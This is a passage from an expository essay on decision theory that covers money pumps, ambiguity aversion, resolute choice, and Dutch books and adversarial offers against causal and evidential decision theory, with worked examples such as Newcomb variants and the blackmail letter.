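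Suppose someone will draw a ball from each urn and announce whether the two match in colour. If they match, red tickets on the two urns win in exactly the same cases, so she has no reason left to prefer the known urn. Suppose that if they differ, she would also be willing to exchange a red ticket on the known urn for one on the other. Then she prefers the known urn now, but knows that she will stop preferring it whatever the announcement is.

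If she still prefers the red ticket on the known urn after hearing that the colours differ, her preference between the black tickets reverses instead. When the colours differ, a red ticket on one urn wins exactly when a black ticket on the other does, so she would now prefer the black ticket on the other urn to the black ticket on the known urn.

To exploit this, the trader gives her a ticket on the known urn, in whichever colour is affected, with a charge too small to change her present preference but large enough to make her swap after either announcement. He then offers to let her keep the ticket and skip the announcement if she pays a little more. She foresees that she would otherwise swap, so she pays, although she could have heard the announcement and kept the ticket without paying extra. This argument uses the same modest assumption about trust as the 2020 pump. Elga and Gustafsson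 conclude that ambiguity aversion is irrational if being open to money pumps is a sign of irrationality, and they grant that many objections to that inference still need answers.

### Keeping to a plan

The coffee drinker who pays $1 to keep A would have done better to refuse all three offers. Backward induction can't lead her to refuse them all, because she knows she would take one of the later cups. In 1990 Edward McClennen proposed that she settle on a plan at the start and carry it out, which he called resolute choice. As Rabinowicz describes it, a resolute agent considers every result she could reach, picks one she finds worth choosing, and takes each step that leads to it.

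With circular preferences, she may have no result to aim for, because she likes each cup less than one of the others, and that may rule them all out. McClennen assumed that something would always be worth choosing. Even if he is right and she plans to keep A, she still needs a reason to refuse B at the last offer, when she prefers B to A and no other offer will follow.

Gustafsson considers six versions of resolute choice and rejects them all. In the most direct version, the agent acts against her preference, which he considers irrational because her preference is meant to take account of everything she cares about. A defender might answer that keeping to the plan is how she avoids paying. But by the last offer, the trader's invitation to pay has passed, and she is choosing only between A and B.

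McClennen's answer, according to Rabinowicz, was that adopting a plan changes what the agent later prefers. Gustafsson replies that if she has to give up her circular preferences to escape the pump, that supports the case against them. In another version of the answer, adopting the plan makes her unable to depart from it, but Gustafsson doubts that plans have this effect on people. He adds that a way to bind herself would be an extra option that the original problem doesn't include, and that she would refuse it if it cost enough.

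She might also care about keeping to her plan, or about not being pumped. Some writers treat this as a second-order preference, a preference about which preferences to act on. Gustafsson thinks it should be counted with everything else she wants, so that at the last offer she compares "A, having kept to the plan" with "B, having broken it". But he sees no reason for her to care about the plan for its own sake once it has served its purpose. Similarly, he regards the lost chance to have A for free as a sunk cost for someone at the third trade of the standard pump. Under the last version, she should follow the plan unless she prefers not to. This is harder to fault, but it doesn't stop her from taking B.

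These objections are strong if the question is whether circular preferences are rational, which is Gustafsson's question. He says his argument isn't meant to show that such preferences are likely to do any harm, or that anyone is likely to meet a money pump. But to a person who wants to keep her money, it matters a great deal that a resolute coffee drinker goes home with A and all her money.

The case for keeping the plan is also stronger than Gustafsson allows. In a note to *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* (2014), Rabinowicz reads McClennen as defending a plan when it is a fair compromise between the agent's earlier and later selves that benefits both. The coffee drinker's plan seems to be such a compromise. Her later self would like B, but she still has A and an unspent dollar only because her earlier self relied on her to refuse.

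Rabinowicz takes a middle position. Most people can bind themselves to some extent, more easily for an hour than for a year. In what he calls wise choice, an agent considers only the plans she expects she would carry out and picks the best of those. He thinks that self-control is good to have but that rationality doesn't require it.

He compares the agent's selves at different times to a married couple with joint property. The wife prefers B to A and A to C, and the husband prefers C to B. If the couple starts with A, a trader can get the wife to exchange A for B, then the husband to exchange B for C, and then the wife to exchange C for A, charging a fee each time. Neither spouse has circular preferences or makes an irrational choice, but together they lose money.

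*Safeguards of a Disunified Mind* argues that all the standard schemes work only on agents who take offers one at a time. An agent who decided on the whole series at once would be safe, provided that she could do the arithmetic and preferred having more to having less. Deciding this way is easy enough when the offers arrive together, but it can be difficult or impossible when they are spread over months. The paper therefore treats money-pump arguments as advice to avoid circular preferences if one is going to decide case by case.

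### What is left for suspicion to do

Like Armendt's cunning bettor, the trader in a money pump is not allowed to know anything relevant that the agent doesn't. For Rabinowicz, this means that if the trader has a definite plan, the agent must know it. This condition makes the argument fairer, but it also removes the usual grounds for suspicion, because the coffee drinker doesn't have to wonder what the trader is planning.

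Suppose she is suspicious anyway. If she distrusts only the invitation to pay for A, she keeps her dollar and goes on to take C, which she considers worse than paying for A. To keep A for free, she must also refuse C and then B. But the offer of B is not suspicious in itself, because by then she has lost nothing, the trader has no further offers to make, and she prefers B to A. A rule of refusing every trade with him would protect her, but it is a form of resolute choice and needs the same defence.

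*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this kind of argument is too restrictive. People remember how they got where they are, and someone who knows that a trader is trying to pump her can just refuse. Gustafsson does assume that the rational choice at any point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. Memory would help in the standard pump, where a person at the third trade can recall that she once had A and has since paid $2. It helps less when the trader asks for payment at the start, because she has nothing to remember yet. In that case, a firm intention about later offers protects her.

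Outside these examples, people seldom know what a trader will do next, so a stranger's first offer is evidence about his later ones. The coffee drinker may be right to wonder whether he will come back or accept a refusal. She is again making an ordinary inference, this time about the next offer instead of the quality of the goods. That inference can make up for her ignorance of the trader's plan, but not for her preferences, which would cost her money even if she knew everything he knew.

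The pay-at-the-start pump is also targeted, because it works only on a customer who reasons backwards and decides one step at a time. A resolute person with the same preferences would refuse every offer, and a shortsighted one would take B for free, so the trader would gain nothing by approaching either. Foresight therefore protects an agent from some targeted offers and exposes her to others.

Foresight does much better for people whose preferences are in order. Gustafsson describes an endless series in which a trader offers more and more money. The agent can stop at any point and keep what she has, but if she never stops, she must give everything back and pay a penalty. Each offer looks good by itself, even to someone who just prefers more money to less. But if rationality required her to accept every offer, accepting the first would lead to the penalty, so she ought to refuse it. Rationality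 therefore can't require her to accept them all. Orderly preferences may still not be enough if the agent's decision rule is at fault, and critics of causal decision theory have devised a two-day Dutch book to show that this theory is.

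## The case that the decision rule is at fault

The two-day Dutch book extends a simpler offer that costs its victim money in a single decision. The victim follows causal decision theory and knows the whole scheme, so warning him would be useless. Critics of the theory conclude that a filter for bad offers wouldn't help him and he needs a different way of valuing his options.

### Two boxes at a dollar each

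In Oesterheld and Conitzer's Adversarial Offer, a seller has two closed boxes for sale at $1 each, and the buyer may take one of them or neither. Yesterday she predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time. The buyer knows all this and has no way of choosing at random that she can't foresee.

| | She predicted box 1 | She predicted box 2 | She predicted no purchase |
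|---|---|---|---|
| He buys box 1 | −$1 | +$2 | +$2 |
| He buys box 2 | +$2 | −$1 | +$2 |
| He buys nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If he buys a box, it is empty when she predicted correctly and holds $3 when she didn't. On average it contains 0.25 × $3 = $0.75, so he loses an average of 25 cents to her. An evidential decision theorist does this calculation and declines to buy.

A causal decision theorist estimates how likely each box is to hold money without treating his own choice as evidence, because it can't affect what is inside. Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₀ be his probabilities that the seller predicted he would buy box 1, box 2 or neither, respectively. Box 1 holds money unless she predicted he would buy it, so its chance of being full is *p*₀ + *p*₂. The chance for box 2 is *p*₀ + *p*₁. The three probabilities sum to 1, so these two chances sum to 1 + *p*₀, and at least one of them must be one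 half or more. He therefore values at least one box at $1.50 or more and buys it, expecting to gain at least 50 cents.

Once the buyer has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty, and he knew beforehand that he would. The seller aims the offer at customers who will accept, since he has nothing to gain from one who will decline.

Her scheme still works with less than 75% accuracy, as long as she does better than the 50% she would get by guessing between the two boxes at random. If her accuracy is ½ + ε, she can replace the $3 with any amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε). The causal theorist will buy a box because the amount is above $2, and the box he buys will be worth less than a dollar on average because the amount is below the upper limit. At 55% accuracy, that limit is about $2.22. If she uses $2.10, he expects to gain at least 5 cents but loses 5.5 cents on average.

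Oesterheld and Conitzer think this is more serious than doing badly in Newcomb's problem, because anyone who can predict causal theorists has a reason to sell them boxes. Someone could concede that taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is a mistake and still keep the causal rule, on the grounds that nobody is likely to offer them a million dollars.

### Paying to avoid the offer

So far the buyer loses only on average, and the two theories disagree about how to work out that average. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add a step that makes the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she tells the buyer that she will cancel the offer if he pays her 20 cents. He can't commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday.

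On Monday the buyer thinks about Tuesday's purchase as an outsider would. He knows that he will buy a box and that it will probably be empty, so he expects to lose 25 cents. He pays the 20 cents instead. He could have kept all his money by refusing on both days.

A more obvious scheme would be to sell him a box and then charge a small fee to take it back, but a buyer who foresaw returning it might not buy it. Charging him first avoids this problem, much as it does with the coffee drinker who pays to keep the cup she already has.

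Paying on Monday is sensible for the causal decision theorist, given what he expects to do on Tuesday. An evidential decision theorist would also pay if she knew she would follow the causal rule by Tuesday. A seller who expects the causal decision theorist to buy a box would prefer him to refuse to pay on Monday, because she would then make 25 cents on average instead of 20. His decision on Tuesday causes the loss, and looking ahead only makes it smaller.

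### Playing again and again

The buyer might learn from his losses. Suppose an agent can choose "zero", choose "one" or leave, and an almost perfect predictor guesses which number it will choose. If the guess is right, the agent loses 1 unit and plays again. If the guess is wrong, the agent wins 3 units and the game ends.

Whatever the causal agent believes about the guess, one of the two numbers has at least a 50% chance of differing from it. Choosing that number seems to be worth at least 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1, so the agent plays. The same calculation still applies after a hundred losses. An evidential agent would leave after a few rounds.

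A causal agent that keeps records can learn as well as any other agent that the predictor always wins. It may be quite sure that if it chooses zero, she will have guessed zero. But the causal rule doesn't use that conditional probability to calculate the value of choosing zero, so more data about the predictor won't help unless the agent also changes how it uses the data.

The sceptics are right that the calculation is too simple, because it treats each round as the last. Suppose a causal agent thinks the two guesses are equally likely to win and expects a loss now to lead to three more. Playing is then worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 4 = −0.5, so it leaves. But if it expects to leave after the next loss anyway, one more round is again worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. It may reason this way every round and so keep playing.

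### Being unpredictable

The best defence of causal decision theory would be to show that nobody can predict a causal theorist well enough to make the offer. Oesterheld and Conitzer doubt this, because people are somewhat predictable even when trying hard not to be. Their example is rock-paper-scissors, which has a similar structure. By October 2020 an online program had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds against people and won 61% more often than it lost. If a computer program chooses without randomness, anyone with its source code can predict it perfectly. A defender would have to claim that such a program can't follow causal decision theory.

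Neal comes close to making that claim about a related problem, which the philosopher Arif Ahmed calls Newcomb insurance. The agent takes one box or two, and then bets on whether the predictor foresaw that choice. If she plans both steps together, causal reasoning leaves her with two plans, both of which involve betting against the predictor. Taking one box pays $75 for certain. Taking both pays $175 if he expected her to take one, and loses $25 if he expected her to take both. As she leans towards either plan, she becomes more confident that he foresaw her choice of boxes, which makes the other plan look better.

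Neal imagines an agent who follows causal decision theory and has a display showing her current choice, a button that changes it, and a timer that runs out at a moment she can't judge. She keeps pressing the button, so the choice showing at the end is a matter of luck. In effect she chooses at random, although she never decided to. Forbidding randomizing would then mean forbidding causal decision theory. Neal also argues that predicting her would take a detailed simulation of her thoughts, because even an uncomfortable chair could change when she last presses the button.

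Neal leaves open whether this argument extends to the Adversarial Offer, where it is harder to apply. Oesterheld and Conitzer's buyer uses his probabilities from before he deliberates, so he picks a box without going back and forth. A buyer who does go back and forth is still safe only if the seller can predict his choice no better than chance. Changing his mind doesn't guarantee that, since people also change their minds in rock-paper-scissors and still lose.

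Tossing a coin would be a more reliable way for the buyer to choose a box. If the seller expects him to buy one of the boxes and can't foresee the toss, he has an even chance of picking the full one and gains 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 on average. But under the causal rule, he never has a positive reason to toss the coin, because he values the toss at the average of the two boxes' values, which can't be higher than the value of the better one. He might toss it if he thought the boxes equally good, but an extra cent in box 1 could make him prefer that box.

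Ahmed makes the same point with higher stakes in a story that Lu sets out and criticizes in *On Dicing with Death*. Death has an appointment with you tomorrow in either Aleppo or Damascus, and he has almost certainly predicted which city you will be in. For a small fee, a merchant offers to choose your city by tossing a coin, and even Death can't foresee how it will land. If your life is worth 10 units and *q* is the probability that Death will be in Damascus, then going to Aleppo is worth 10*q* and staying in Damascus is worth 10(1 − *q*). One of these must be at least 5. The coin toss is worth 5 minus the fee, so a causal theorist never pays for it, even though it would give him an even chance of living instead of almost none.

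Lu defends the causal verdict. Death can apparently foresee every human choice but not the toss of a coin, and Lu argues that the story is incomplete until someone explains how. Given an explanation, Lu finds it much less obvious that the coin is worth buying. The demand for an explanation is fair, but the seller of boxes can meet it more easily than Death can. She only needs to predict slightly better than chance, and a person can be that predictable without having any influence over a coin.

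She can also empty both boxes if she sees the buyer toss a coin before he opens them. He then loses about a dollar if he buys at random, so he goes back to choosing for himself and loses as before. Without a visible coin, she would need something like a brain scan to catch him reciting a counting rhyme. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider this no less realistic than predicting his choice. A simpler precaution would be to leave both boxes empty whenever she *predicts* that he will randomize, but a buyer who expected her to predict that would decline, so this wouldn't reliably take his money. To fix this, she would have to put larger sums in the boxes the more likely he thought they were to be empty.

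### Waiting for a stable choice

Many causal theorists would say that the buyer stops thinking too soon. Once he decides on box 1, he has strong evidence that it is empty, and he should take this into account before he pays. An option is ratifiable if it still looks best by the causal calculation once the agent knows he is about to choose it. Taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is ratifiable, because it is worth $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box, whatever the agent believes about the prediction.

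In the Adversarial Offer, the buyer has no ratifiable option unless he can randomize. If he knows he is about to buy one box, he thinks the other is probably full and would rather buy that one. If he knows he is about to decline, he thinks both boxes are probably full and would rather buy either of them. With an unpredictable coin, choosing each box half the time is ratifiable and makes money. But if the seller leaves both boxes empty when she expects him to use a coin, that option isn't ratifiable either.

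Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, accepts this result but draws a different conclusion. On the version of the causal theory he prefers, an option must maximize expected utility at the time of choice, so the buyer can't rationally buy a box or decline to, and should stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer expects to make a profit. He should then refuse to pay the 20 cents on Monday, and he will do better than the evidential theorist, who only breaks even.

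Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, names Frank Arntzenius, James Joyce and Brad Armendt as advocates of this approach, called "dynamic deliberation", in which the agent's beliefs and leanings adjust to each other as he thinks. It corrects a fault in the buyer Oesterheld and Conitzer describe, who ignores readily available evidence.

But the seller profits only if she fails to foresee how the buyer's indecision ends. Schwarz grants that if she can foresee it, the buyer has no stable choice and no stable state of indecision. He suggests that either declining is then intuitively better than buying, or rationality neither forbids nor requires anything. The theory does not endorse buying a box in either case. Schwarz also thinks it is all right for the buyer to pay on Monday if he expects to do something stupid on Tuesday.

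This shows that the theory doesn't recommend a loss, but it helps the buyer less, because he still has to decide what to do on Tuesday. The reason to decline is that whichever box he buys will probably be empty, and that is an evidential calculation. Schwarz can recommend declining, but he hasn't shown how causal reasoning supports it.

### Changing the plan, the probabilities or the attitude to risk

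Another repair applies only to the two-day version. On Tuesday the buyer could follow the plan he would have committed to on Monday if he had been able to. He has four plans to compare: pay the fee, buy box 1, buy box 2, or refuse everything. Refusing everything is 20 cents better than paying the fee whatever the seller predicted, so he never pays the fee, and this removes the certain loss. The repair doesn't help him if he is offered only the boxes, because his plan then consists of a single choice.

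Following a plan made at his first decision also makes his later decisions depend on irrelevant events. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine someone who decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, has his brain scanned by a predictor on Friday, and faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If his plan starts on Thursday, he takes one box, because committing to that then would have influenced the scan. Without the peppermint decision, his first decision would come after the scan, and he would take two. It is also unclear what he should do if his wife decides on Monday whether to pay the 20 cents from their joint account. She has the same beliefs and wants the same outcome, but no single person is making a two-day plan.

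Of the possible repairs, Oesterheld and Conitzer most favor dropping the assumption that the buyer has one definite set of probabilities. He might reasonably consider several, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and one on which box 2 is. If he judges each option by the set that makes it look worst, each box looks like a bad buy, and he declines. He can still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, since that is better by $1,000 on every set. Borchert (2023), discussing a similar case, also thinks that decision theorists should pay more attention to such imprecise beliefs, and that the considerations carry over to the Adversarial Offer.

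Some philosophers object that a rational person should always accept one of two complementary bets, meaning bets that can't both lose. The two boxes are roughly such a pair, because at least one is full. But the causal theorist loses his money by accepting one of the pair. A more worrying problem is that a person who judges by the worst set of probabilities is typically ambiguity-averse, and the money pump that Elga and Gustafsson describe works on such people, so he may avoid paying for a box but then pay not to hear an announcement.

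Solomon instead defends causal theorists with Lara Buchak's theory of risk aversion, in which an agent can give the chance of a better outcome less than its full weight. If the buyer squares that chance, an even chance of $3 counts as a quarter. A box is then worth only 75 cents to him, so he declines. But once he is about to decline, he thinks each box is at least 75% likely to be full. Even after squaring, a box is then worth at least about $1.69, and he wants to buy it again. Risk aversion changes what he does at even odds but doesn't give him a stable choice.

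### Whether losing over time proves anything

A causal theorist can also accept the losses but deny that they show irrationality. People often have reason to see a choice differently at different times. Before Newcomb's predictor examines her, a causal theorist would pay to commit herself to taking one box, because the commitment would influence the prediction. After the examination, she takes both if she hasn't committed herself. If both boxes are transparent, an evidential theorist would also pay beforehand to commit herself to one box, but without that commitment she takes both once she has seen what is in them.

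Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that in these cases the causal theorist loses her influence over the prediction in the meantime, and the evidential theorist learns what the boxes contain. Nothing of the kind happens between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller made her prediction on Sunday. The buyer disagrees with himself only because Tuesday's choice is no longer in the future.

In *Escaping the Cycle*, Gallow defends a causal theorist who loses even more plainly. There are three boxes, A, B and C, in a circle. The predictor leaves nothing in the box she expects you to end up with, puts $100 in the next one, and puts an invoice for $100 in the one after that. She is right 80% of the time. You tell an assistant which box you want, and he offers to let you switch to the next box for $60, with no further changes allowed.

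Say you asked for A. By the causal calculation, B is worth $70 more than A, however likely you think you are to switch, so you pay the $60 to switch. You now have B, which you could have asked for at the start. Whichever box you end up with has an 80% chance of being worth nothing, a 10% chance of holding $100 and a 10% chance of costing you $100, so you have spent $60 on a box that is worth nothing on average.

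Causal theorists usually say they end up poorer in Newcomb's problem because the predictor gave them less to choose from. Gallow admits that this explanation fails here, because someone who saw no difference between A and B would keep the $60 in the same circumstances. He argues instead that a person at different times is like several people who can't coordinate. Just as farmers who each act rationally can ruin their village's common pasture, a person who can't bind her later self can ruin herself by acting rationally at each time.

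Schwarz rejects the comparison with the tragedy of the commons. Farmers ruin a pasture because each cares about his own herd. That can't happen between your earlier and later selves, because both want the largest total. Schwarz thinks instead that the predictor treats causal and evidential theorists differently. A causal theorist who asks for A finds a bill in it, because the predictor expected a switch to B, whereas an evidential theorist who asks for A and keeps it finds nothing there. Schwarz admits that paying $60 still looks odd, but he thinks switching is correct, because you can't change the prediction and the next box is better either way.

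Spencer's *An argument against causal decision theory* gives a better example for Gallow's side, although Spencer is a critic of the theory. In this variant of Newcomb insurance, a transparent box holds $10. An opaque box holds $50 if the predictor expected you to leave the transparent box, and a $50 debt if the predictor expected you to take both. After choosing, you must bet on whether the prediction was right.

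| | Opaque box holds $50 | Opaque box holds a $50 debt |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet that he was right | $75 | −$125 |
| Take one box, bet that he was wrong | $25 | $25 |
| Take both, bet that he was right | −$15 | −$15 |
| Take both, bet that he was wrong | $135 | −$65 |

The predictor is right 90% of the time, so at the second step any sensible person bets that he was right. A causal theorist foresees this. If she thinks the box's two possible contents are equally likely, she values taking one box at −$25 and taking both at −$15, so she takes both. She loses $15 for certain, when she could have made $25 for certain. Spencer sees nothing irrational in either step. Her earlier and later selves have different evidence about the box, since only the later one knows what she chose. They are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does what is better for herself and both end up worse off.

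Spencer agrees with Gallow that losing money over time doesn't prove anyone irrational, so his argument against the causal rule relies on a different principle. If one choice includes an option that you know pays $40, and another pays $35 whatever you do, a rational person prefers the first, because having more options should never make a perfectly rational agent worse off.

He applies this principle to a case called the Frustrater, which he devised with Ian Wells. You may take box A, box B, or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor has divided $100 between the boxes. If she expected you to take one of the boxes, she put all the money in the other. If she expected you to take the envelope, she put $50 in each box. By the causal calculation, the boxes are worth $100 in total, so at least one is worth $50 or more, and a causal theorist never takes the envelope.

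Now suppose a causal theorist must first choose between two rooms. Room 1 pays $35, and in Room 2 she faces the Frustrater. She knows that in Room 2 she would take a box and almost certainly find it empty, so she chooses Room 1. Room 2 can look worse to her even if the predictor is much less reliable, as in an example of Spencer's where it is worth $26 to her. She therefore accepts a certain $35 over a room where she could take a certain $40.

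The causal theorist is right to choose Room 1, given what she knows about herself. Spencer argues that her mistake is being the kind of person who would take a box in Room 2, and that a rational person would never need protection from that disposition. The prisoner's dilemma defence also doesn't apply to his argument. If she thinks the two boxes are equally likely to be full, her earlier and later selves both prefer every plan that involves Room 2 to the $35 in Room 1, yet she still goes into Room 1.

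A causal theorist could respond by valuing her future choices the same way she values her present ones. She would then prefer Room 2, as Spencer's principle requires, although this repair doesn't satisfy the principle in every problem. It also wouldn't make her richer. If she still took a box once inside, she would usually leave with nothing instead of $35.

### What to put in its place

The obvious replacement is evidential decision theory. Its followers decline the boxes, refuse to pay on Monday, take the envelope and leave the repeated game. Followers of several newer theories that recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem would also decline the boxes.

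Gallow thinks the proposed solution is worse than the problem it is meant to solve. He imagines an evidential theorist choosing between two boxes on behalf of an orphan called Oliver. Box L holds $100 if the predictor expected her to take L, and otherwise it is empty. Box M always holds $10 more than L. The predictor is right 90% of the time, so she values L at $90 and M at $20. Oliver can see inside both boxes and begs her to take M, but she would still take L. The organizers then offer to let Oliver tell her what he sees, and say they will take $60 from him if she refuses to listen. If she listens, she will take M, which she values at $20. If she refuses, she can take L, which she values at $30 after the $60 is deducted. She therefore refuses to listen, and Oliver loses $60.

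The story is uncomfortable, but her refusal isn't obviously a mistake. Over many rounds, the orphans whose guardians refuse to listen go home with $30 on average, compared with $20 for those whose guardians listen. A causal theorist will answer that the first group had fuller boxes. This is the old disagreement about Newcomb's problem, which Oliver doesn't settle.

An agent can give up the orthodox rule and still take both boxes. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells reject the dominance principle behind the usual argument for taking both boxes, but defend taking both on other grounds. As Neal reports, they rule out decision rules based on a quantity to which the agent lacks "stable access". She has stable access to a quantity if there is an option she can know maximizes it, and she would still know this after choosing that option. Causal expected utility passes this test in Newcomb's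 problem, where taking both boxes still looks best after she chooses it, but fails in the Adversarial Offer, where every option looks wrong as soon as the buyer settles on it. A theory built on this test could therefore keep the causal answer in Newcomb's problem without requiring the buyer to accept the seller's offer.

Some revisions of the decision rule would not protect the buyer. Gallow also rejects the orthodox causal rule, and proposes comparing options in pairs. For each option, the agent asks how much better it would look than the other if he had just learned that he had chosen it. Someone who learned that he had bought a box would think buying 25 cents worse than declining. Someone who learned that he had declined would think declining at least $1.25 worse than buying, because both boxes would probably be full. Buying does better in this comparison, so a follower of Gallow's theory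 would still buy and lose money to the seller.

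## The case that a rigged problem proves nothing against a rule

A causal theorist who has lost money to the seller of boxes can say that the seller designed the offer to beat him, and that someone else could design one to beat an evidential theorist or a follower of any other rule. On this view, losing to such a seller is bad luck and doesn't show that the loser chose badly.

### Riches for the irrational

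The view began as a defence of taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. One-boxers usually leave with the million, and they often ask two-boxers why they aren't rich if they are so smart.

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis answered that two-boxers never had any choice about the million. When they chose, there was no million to be had, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". Allan Gibbard and William Harper had argued similarly in 1978 that if a good predictor rewards people she expects to be irrational, irrational people will get rich.

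In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), Wells describes an observer who puts $1 million in the opaque box for people with blue eyes and nothing in it for anyone else. If blue-eyed people happen to take one box and green-eyed people take both, the blue-eyed people get rich, although each of them leaves $1,000 behind for no reason. Wells thinks Newcomb's predictor does much the same. If she works from a brain scan, she rewards people with a neural property that one-boxers usually have.

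A one-boxer will reply that the observer isn't predicting anyone's choice. Someone who knows her own eye colour learns nothing about what is in the box from her decision, so even an evidential decision theorist would take both boxes.

Lewis called the debate a standoff, because one-boxers can consistently go on thinking that their riches prove something. He asked whether a predictor could also reward choices that are irrational by the evidential rule, and found that she couldn't if the agent knew her plan, because every case leads to a contradiction. If taking one box is irrational, it is a sign of a million dollars, which makes it rational by the evidential rule. If taking both is irrational, it is a sign of a million and an extra thousand, which again makes it rational. If neither is irrational, the predictor never leaves a million, and taking both is better by $1,000, which makes taking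 one box irrational.

But a version of the taunt works against evidential theorists too. In a variant that Wells discusses, the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing, or pay a fee to choose without looking. Like Oliver's guardian, an evidential theorist would rather not know, because once she has looked she will take both boxes, which is evidence that the opaque box is empty. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, she would pay up to $799,000 not to look. Someone who looks and still takes one box usually gets the million without paying a fee.

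In a dialogue in *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer complains to a one-boxer that "you had more money in front of you", then reminds her of a similar game with transparent boxes. An evidential theorist who thinks that riches prove rationality has to explain why she wouldn't leave the extra thousand in that game too.

### A problem for every rule

Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, shows how to construct a problem in which followers of any chosen rule can do worse than other people. The agent may take only one of two boxes. The clear box holds $1,000. The opaque box is empty if the rule permits taking it, and otherwise holds $2,000. The agent knows all this.

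If the rule permits only the clear box, its followers get $1,000 and anyone who disobeys it gets $2,000. If the rule permits only the opaque box, its followers get nothing and anyone who disobeys gets $1,000. If the rule permits either, the opaque box is empty, so a follower may end up with nothing while someone who always takes the clear box gets $1,000. Adding an exception to the rule for this one problem doesn't help, because an organizer can fill the boxes again according to the amended rule.

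The recipe avoids the usual complaints about Newcomb's problem. Nobody has to predict the agent, since the organizer only needs to work out what the rule permits. The boxes hold the same amounts for everyone, so the losers can't say the winners were offered more money. An agent's payoff depends on which box it takes, whatever its reason for taking it.

One reply is that people who know they follow different rules have different beliefs when they choose, so they face different problems. Skalse points out that this would also rule out comparing one-boxers with two-boxers who can foresee their own choices. Another reply is that a rule permitting only the clear box is right, because its followers get $1,000 and would get nothing if the rule told them to take the other box. But an agent who breaks this rule and takes the other box gets $2,000, and doesn't seem to be wrong either. What is rational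 would then depend on which rule the agent already follows.

So no rule earns the most in every problem, but this doesn't mean that a swindler can profit from every rule. For example, a follower who takes the clear box gains $1,000 that someone else provided.

### The blackmail letter

Evidential decision theory can also be exploited. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an artificial agent that has grown rich on the stock market. It thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal at a company it has invested in, which would cost the agent $150 million.

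An honest researcher finds out whether there is a scandal. He also reads the agent's source code and predicts perfectly whether it would pay $100 million in response to a certain letter. He sends the letter if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. The letter explains this procedure and asks for the $100 million.

An evidential agent that gets the letter pays, because if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, whereas if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. A causal agent refuses, because paying can't undo a scandal. The two agents have very different prospects before any letter arrives.

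| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that would pay | Letter arrives, loses $100 million | No letter, loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
| Agent that would refuse | No letter, loses nothing | Letter arrives, loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

The agent that pays expects to lose 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million, and the agent that refuses expects to lose only 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million. The scandal is equally likely for both. If the evidential agent could commit to refusing before the researcher made his prediction, it would pay up to $99.6 million to do so.

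An evidential theorist can correctly answer that, among agents holding the letter, those who pay are $50 million better off, but this comparison is misleading. An agent that would pay receives the letter 99.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% for an agent that would refuse. It therefore compares nearly all the payers with a few refusers who were going to lose $150 million anyway.

The researcher also knows more than the agent, which the usual rules for a Dutch book forbid. But the agent knows exactly how the researcher uses his information, and it loses nothing by refusing.

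A better excuse is that the scheme needs extraordinary accuracy. Suppose the researcher's prediction is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is a scandal. Most letters that refusers receive then result from wrong predictions, and a refuser with a letter has only a 28% chance of facing a scandal. It expects to lose about $43 million by refusing, which is less than it would lose by paying, so even an evidential agent refuses. The researcher has to be right about 99.8% of the time before an evidential agent pays. If the chance of a scandal were 50%, he would have to be right about 83% of the time. By comparison, the seller in the Adversarial Offer can make money by predicting correctly 55% of the time.

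*A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) describes a Dutch book that needs neither a predictor nor private information. Beauty, the agent it exploits, wakes on Monday and again on Tuesday, when she has no memory of Monday. One fair coin determines whether Monday's room is white or black. Another determines whether Tuesday's room is grey or the opposite colour to Monday's.

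Before the experiment, a bookmaker offers Beauty a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if the second coin makes Tuesday's room grey. Whenever she wakes in a white or black room, he offers her a bet that costs 24 and pays 33 if that coin came up the other way. If Tuesday's room is grey, she buys one bet of each kind and loses 2, spending 44 to get back 42. Otherwise she buys the first bet once and the second kind twice, and again loses 2, spending 68 to get back 66.

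Both theories accept the first bet, which is worth 21 on average. Suppose Beauty then wakes in a white room, which leaves a two-thirds chance that Tuesday's room isn't grey. A causal theorist values the second bet at 22, two-thirds of 33, and declines because she would have to risk 24. An evidential theorist treats accepting as a sign that she also accepts in the black room. She therefore sees a two-thirds chance of gaining 9 twice and a one-third chance of losing 24, for an average gain of 4.

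Conitzer explains the bettor's mistake as a biased sample. Being in a white room rules out a black room on Monday followed by a grey one on Tuesday, the only sequence in which accepting the bet in a black room loses money. Few people will meet this bookmaker, because his scheme requires a bettor with amnesia. Agents who maximize expected utility with no upper limit face a simpler form of exploitation in Pascal's mugging, where a stranger asks for a little money and promises an astronomical reward.

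### What counts as a fair problem

If every rule does badly somewhere, a critic needs a way to tell which failures matter. Yudkowsky and Soares propose one in *Functional Decision Theory*. In their theory, an agent asks which output of its decision procedure would have the best results, including results caused by other people predicting that output.

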